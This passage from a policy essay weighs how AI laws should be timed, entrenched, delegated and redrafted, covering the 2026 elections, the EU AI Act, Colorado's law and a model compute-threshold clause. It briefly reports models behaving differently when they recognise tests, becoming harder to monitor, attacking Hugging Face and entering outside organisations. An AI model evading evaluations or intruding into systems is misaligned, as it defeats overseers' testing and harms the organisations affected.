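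The industry then did badly. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Gage counts 41 local votes on data centres, 40 of which went against the industry. By 6 November, the industry's opponents had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side.

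Observers disagree about how much AI affected the national result. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, published by The Information, credits the Democrats' victory partly to voters' anxiety about AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both could be right, because people can care about an issue without changing their vote over it.

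In Callander's terms, the industry has plenty of money but very little public sympathy. That makes *w* higher than it looked in June, and Hashim now considers strong AI legislation much more likely. But *w* is still too low for waiting to be safe. On the morning after the election, Hashim counted up to 56 Senate seats for Democrats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The president can also veto a bill. And Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide, because the Democrats who won are a varied group and agree on little about AI. Even if a future federal bill had a 90 per cent chance of passing each of these three hurdles, which is a generous estimate, its overall chance would be 0.9³, or about 0.73, below the threshold of 0.77.

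Freitas-Groff's study of state referendums gives a rough check. Just under 40 per cent of the policies that voters narrowly rejected were in force a century later. Some of the others probably deserved to fail. If 60 per cent of the rejected policies were good and only good ones passed later, a good policy had about a 67 per cent chance (0.4 ÷ 0.6) of eventually passing. *w* could be higher for the adviser's bill, because it would be postponed to wait for evidence rather than defeated, and because AI bills have unusually determined supporters. But the legislature would need to act within a few years, whereas the rejected policies had a century to pass.

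Public sympathy may also not stay this low. Businesses and families that come to depend on AI may oppose rules that would interrupt it, and voters tend to lose interest in any subject. The Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the worked choice supports her if a reasonable bill can pass now. If no such bill can pass, building capacity is the best use of the time.

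### Different answers for different clauses

The adviser does not have to give one answer for the whole bill, because legislators know much more about some clauses than others. The estimates might look like this:

| Clause | Chance it is right | Value if right | Cost if wrong | Cost of waiting | Waiting wins if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report test results to the government | 90% | 20 | 2 | 1 | Never |
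| Developers pay for the harm they cause | 80% | 100 | 60 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Developers must run one specified set of tests | 40% | 100 | 60 | 10 | 0.35 |

Reporting should start at once, because it imposes little burden and provides the evidence legislators would otherwise wait for. Legislators should probably pass the liability clause now too, since they can make developers pay for harm without knowing which precautions work best. They should delay the specified tests, because developers may within months replace the models those tests were written for.

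If the bill's sponsors insist on a single vote, the adviser can add up the values of the clauses. Passing all three now is worth 17.8 + 68 + 4 = 89.8. Postponing all three is worth 138*w* − 21, which is better only if *w* is above about 0.80. On these estimates, and with the Senate and the White House as they are, the legislator should vote for the whole bill even though one of its clauses is premature.

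## Drafting a rule that can be corrected but not hollowed out

The clause on specified tests will need changing soon after the bill passes, so the adviser could let an agency rewrite the tests as models improve. But an agency or legislature with the power to fix mistakes can use the same power to remove protections if it is captured. In its first year, the agency might drop a test because new models have memorised the answers. Five years later, under a head recruited from the industry, it might replace every test with a questionnaire.

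Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. Carvão and colleagues, summarising the economist George Stigler, explain that companies with a lot at stake try harder to influence rules than the public, whose members each have little at stake. These companies often succeed because they know more than the regulator or can offer its staff their next job. The drafter therefore has to decide how difficult each clause should be to change.

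### What to protect from change

Entrenchment makes a law harder to repeal than an ordinary one, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. It is worth doing only if

*a* × *H* > *c* × *M*

where *a* is the chance that entrenchment stops somebody from wrongly removing the provision, *H* is the harm this prevents, *c* is the chance that entrenchment blocks a correction the provision needs, and *M* is the harm from being stuck with the mistake. The numbers below are invented, but the order of the rows would survive large changes to them.

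| Provision | *a* × *H* | *c* × *M* | Entrench? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected legislators can amend any AI law | 5% × 1,000 = 50 | 1% × 100 = 1 | Yes |
| Injured people can go to court | 15% × 100 = 15 | 3% × 50 = 1.5 | Yes |
| AI systems can never be legal persons | 10% × 100 = 10 | 30% × 100 = 30 | No |
| A fixed computing threshold | 20% × 50 = 10 | 90% × 50 = 45 | No |

Thresholds, definitions and tests describe a changing technology, so they will nearly always need correcting. Access to courts and the power to amend are worth having however AI develops.

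There are reasonable arguments against entrenching any rule. Later legislators will know more about AI than today's, and their voters have as much right to decide. The industry may also have captured the present legislature already, and could then use it to entrench a cap on its own liability. And people enforcing a two-thirds rule can bend it in an emergency, whereas an AGI-enforced institution might apply it for ever.

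These objections are very strong against entrenching a policy on AI, but much weaker against protecting the power to amend, because that protection leaves the choice with later majorities. The wording of the protection still matters, since a clause saying that only humans may ever take part in lawmaking would settle a question about digital minds that nobody can answer yet. That question would stay open if the clause said instead that no official or AI system may block an elected legislature from amending the law.

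### Constitutions, ballots and treaties

An ordinary statute can't do much to entrench a rule, because the US Congress and the British Parliament can each repeal an earlier statute by simple majority, whatever its terms. Stronger entrenchment requires a constitution or something like one.

Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. That protects bad provisions as well as good ones. Prohibition, which entered the Constitution in 1919, lasted almost 14 years even though millions ignored it. Germany's 1949 constitution goes further and forbids amending its protections for human dignity and the basic principles of democracy. Those protections have held, but no government has seriously tried to remove them, so their survival is weak evidence that such a ban would withstand a serious attempt.

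Treaties can bind governments that would otherwise relax their rules to compete, and the Montreal Protocol shows that the parties to a treaty can also tighten its rules as they gain experience. But most treaties let a country leave after giving notice, as the United States has twice done with the Paris climate agreement.

California's legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters passed by ballot unless that law allows it. Proposition 24, a privacy law that voters approved in 2020, lets legislators amend it by simple majority if the amendment furthers the law's purpose. This is useful because legislators can fix a bad definition without going back to the voters, but a court can strike down an amendment that undermines that purpose. However, both sides will claim to be furthering the purpose, and a judge has to decide which of them is right.

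### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Without such a clause, the law stays in force if legislators do nothing.

Expiry dates have a poor record, because laws can outlast them or lapse despite public support. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent when the date came. The liability cap for nuclear power was originally set to last ten years and has lasted decades longer. Yet the federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 without anyone having to vote for repeal, when polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it.

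Suppose a law that benefits a well-organised group has a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time it is due to expire, while a law that benefits the public at large has a 60 per cent chance. The first law then has an 81 per cent chance of surviving four renewals (0.95⁴), and the second has only a 13 per cent chance (0.6⁴). Sunset clauses are therefore worst for laws that protect the public at large, which are the ones a drafter would most like to keep. They suit temporary powers whose loss would do little harm, such as the emergency AI-drafted amendments considered earlier.

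Scheduled reviews avoid the sudden lapse of a rule but are easy to ignore. The European Commission, for example, ignored its duty to report on the GMO directive. Texas has had more success. It gives most state agencies an expiry date, and since 1977 a commission with its own staff has reviewed each one before that date. The legislature has abolished or merged dozens of agencies as a result. The reviews happen because the staff are paid to do them and because an agency closes if the legislature does not act on them.

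### Definitions an agency can update

California's SB 1047, the safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that this threshold would have been obsolete within months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. That figure somewhat understates the total cost because it leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is so large that the threshold would still have been obsolete.

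Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to an agency, which can change them without a new bill. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 did this. Legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them, which is a reasonable aim. Agencies are also less accountable to voters, and courts may object if a legislature gives them unlimited authority over a question of great economic importance.

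The most common problem with delegation is delay. Proposition 24 required a new agency to write rules on automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that those rules take effect on 1 January 2027, more than six years after the vote, and that until now that part of the law has been little more than a placeholder. Delegation makes quick correction possible, but an agency that is understaffed or pressured by lobbyists can still take longer than a legislature.

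### Duties that depend on what a model can do

An if-then duty applies only after a stated event. For example, if tests show that a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, its developer must add specified safeguards before release. Such a duty places no burden on developers while models are harmless, and lawmakers do not have to guess when models will become dangerous.

Most experience with if-then duties comes from promises companies made to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold in the company's own policy. This is encouraging because the company did not wait for proof. But Anthropic had also written the policy, run the tests and judged the results.

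If-then duties fail when the test that triggers them is unreliable. A developer can run a weak test, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November the European Commission asked developers about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A drafter should therefore require the developer to show that the capability is absent, because developers benefit from not knowing if the duty starts only once somebody shows that the capability is present.

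A purpose-based standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, needs no threshold. It is the best defence against a company that uses AI to find gaps in the wording. But companies dislike not knowing in advance what will satisfy a judge, and will press legislators to write exact rules or remove the standard. Colorado's legislature has already given in to that pressure.

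### Legal infrastructure

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that lawmakers spend too much effort on the content of AI rules and too little on the institutions that would produce and apply them. Hadfield proposes three such institutions.

The first is a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computing and data they used, where the data came from, what they tested and what they know about the risks. They would not have to pass any test. Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly suggested in 2023 that the register start just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model. They chose that threshold because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond it, and did not claim that models became dangerous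 at that size.

Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, as employers check that a new worker may legally work. Customers would then do much of the enforcement, and a foreign developer could not sell without registering. The government could also stop a model quickly by suspending its registration, a power to block releases that Winter and Bullock's programme lacks. However, the government could also use this power against a safe model because its developer had annoyed the president. And suspension would not stop a criminal who had downloaded the model and ignored the register.

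The second proposal is to register AI agents. Hadfield borrows an example from Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by selling goods online. Over several months, it might sign contracts with suppliers, hire people and break consumer law. Anyone who wants to sue over this needs a name and an address. Corporations already have to register both, so that claimants don't have to track down every shareholder. An agent's entry would name the person or company responsible for it. If a legislature later let agents own property and be sued, the entry would also show what the agent owned.

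This would solve the customer's problem in the furniture shop, provided the shop's agent was registered as one agent with 400 copies. Registration makes any rule about who should pay enforceable, but it doesn't settle what that rule should be. Hadfield would leave liability to separate laws, so the register could survive even if legislators changed their minds about it.

The third proposal, which Hadfield developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a market in regulation. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to sign up with one of them and follow its technical rules. A private regulator could attract investors and hire specialists whom a government could not afford. It would lose its licence if its customers missed the target.

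The danger is that AI companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. Hadfield replies that a regulator that is too lenient can lose its licence, and therefore its customers. She thinks such a regulator is probably no more likely to be captured than a public agency, whose budget depends on politicians.

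That reply works well when failures are frequent enough to count, but badly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's customers have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year and a lenient one's have a 1 per cent chance. After five years, the strict regulator would have a 99.5 per cent chance of a clean record and the lenient one a 95 per cent chance. The government could not tell them apart by results, so it would have to inspect their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Licensed regulators are therefore a promising idea for self-driving cars or software that screens job applicants, but a doubtful one for models that could help start a pandemic.

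California may soon provide evidence. It enacted SB 813 this year, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The version introduced in 2025 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers.

### What has happened to the first AI laws

The first AI laws are a small test of whether early rules become locked in.

| Law or agreement | Position in early December 2026 |
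|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Rules for general-purpose models enforceable since August; most high-risk duties postponed until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Repealed before it took effect; narrower replacement due on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's deep-synthesis rules (2022) | Joined by broader generative-AI rules in August 2023 |
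| Federal override of state AI laws | Rejected by the Senate in 2025; since pursued through the courts |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary; first deadline on 31 December |

Colorado's law, one of the first broad state laws on AI, required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. After one postponement, the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original was due to start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It also lets people ask for human review of some decisions.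 EPIC, a privacy group, objects that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says that such a promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The complaint is fair, because the final rules will appear only shortly before they apply. The promise also shows that an official can soften a law considerably without changing its text.

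In Europe, the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), partly because the private bodies writing the technical standards had not finished. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the original duties are excessive and complains that the Omnibus only delayed them. On that view, Europe had the power to correct its law but postponed doing so.

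The same Omnibus shows that the EU can add a protection quickly when people are paying attention. In January the Commission opened an investigation into sexual images made with Grok. By July the EU had banned AI systems that generate such images without consent, effective 2 December. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices, up from eight.

In both Colorado and Europe, lawmakers rewrote the rules just before they were due to take effect. A start date concentrates lobbying much as an expiry date does, and by then hardly anyone has spent money on complying or seen the benefits. So the text of an early AI law is far from locked in during its first two years. These cases can't show what happens later, because the state policies Freitas-Groff studied became hard to change only after interest in them had faded.

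China rewrote its rules faster still. Its internet regulator and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) describes how the rules and even their terminology were soon out of date, and how broader measures on "generative AI" took effect in August 2023. The newer measures rely on the earlier rules for labelling artificial images and video, so an early definition remains in use. China could move this fast because its regulators and ministries can issue such rules without a vote in the legislature, which also lets them tighten censorship just as quickly.

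### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic over a model that entered three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient.

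Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If they are right, Europe's main AI law does not cover the most serious known incidents, because the developers had not yet released the models. A drafter in 2021 could reasonably have assumed that a product could do no harm before it was sold.

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. An open letter summarised by Uuk asks the Commission to go further if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market, and warns that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. Four months of questions without a reported fine is not yet a sign of failure, but it would become one if the AI Office received inadequate answers again and did not use its power to test the models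 itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that these first choices will decide whether companies take the accompanying code of practice seriously.

American enforcement of AI-specific laws has hardly begun. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Winter and Bullock note that its whistleblower protection is narrow, since it covers only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. AI Law Tracker lists the RAISE Act as taking effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law.

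### Federal override and the White House accord

Supporters of a federal override reasonably argue that developers have to sell in every state, and that Congress could correct one national law more easily than fifty legislatures could correct the same mistake in their own laws. But the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would not have replaced those laws with anything. If transformative AI arrived during that decade, lawmakers would have had to start with no rules in place.

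The administration then set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, through a presidential order of December 2025. Such an order cannot itself repeal state laws. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* reports that when Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's law in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado replaced the law a few weeks later. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure to do so, but industry had been lobbying against the original law for two years. The case could still delay the new law.

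On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's name for all AI, but Arnold & Porter explained in November that the order introducing the term did not change the legal definition. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

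The accord is easy to correct and just as easy to abandon, because no court can enforce it. It could still influence later law. If the auditors' methods become normal practice, Congress will probably copy them, and the companies that hired the first auditors will have helped choose those methods.

### Redrafting a computing threshold

Suppose the adviser's bill says this:

> Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, its developer must run the tests in Schedule 1.

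SB 53 uses the same number. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵, a tenth of that, poses "systemic risk", but lets the Commission change the figure and designate models below it. Winter and Bullock object that the Act's core definitions are still fixed, in particular its decision to regulate models rather than companies. As a result, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

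A better clause might read:

> 1. A developer must register a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used to train any model whose answers it learned from, or if it matches a registered model on the agency's published tests.
> 2. Nobody may connect a registered model to outside computers, or offer it to customers, until an approved tester has shown that it lacks the dangerous capabilities in Schedule 1 or that safeguards control them.
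> 3. The agency may change the threshold for operations, the tests and Schedule 1 if it publishes its evidence and the change furthers the aim of preventing catastrophic harm. A court may cancel a change that does not further that aim.
> 4. The agency must review the threshold every year. If it misses the deadline, the threshold falls by two-thirds.
> 5. The agency may suspend a registration for 30 days. Only a court may extend the suspension.

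The rule keeps the computing threshold because a developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross it, but crossing it now leads only to registration, which makes errors less harmful. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and easily fall below a fixed threshold. The comparison with registered models is meant to catch such a model. Counting the operations used to train any models it learned from stops a developer from evading the rule by training a huge model privately and releasing a small one that has learned from its answers.

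Paragraph 2 refers to connecting a model to outside computers instead of "releasing" it, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. The tester must be independent and must show that a danger is absent or under control, so a developer gains nothing by testing badly. Small developers may struggle to pay for this, so the agency should pay for their tests. Otherwise, the clause will help the largest companies stay dominant.

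The purpose test in paragraph 3 comes from Proposition 24. The agency can raise the threshold if ordinary models start to cross it, but it has to produce evidence that the models it exempts are safe. Replacing every test with a questionnaire would fail in court, if somebody could bring the case. US federal courts hear cases only from people with a concrete injury, and a weakened test injures nobody until something goes wrong. A bill in Congress could partly solve this by giving rival developers and state attorneys general a right to the agency's evidence, since courts already recognise a refusal to hand it over as an injury.

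Paragraph 4 gives the annual review a consequence, so a company that wants the number to stay high has a reason to help the agency finish on time. SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the officials who conduct it can only make recommendations to the legislature. Paragraph 5 keeps Hadfield's off-switch but limits how long an official can use it without persuading a judge.

A later legislature can still repeal all five paragraphs with one vote, but it would have to do so openly and could not leave the work to an agency that nobody was watching. The clause also depends on testers being able to show that a capability is absent, which they cannot yet do reliably for a model that can detect when it is being tested. Until they can, the clause's wording on safeguards will matter more than its wording on capabilities, and the agency should spend its first budget on checking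 safeguards.
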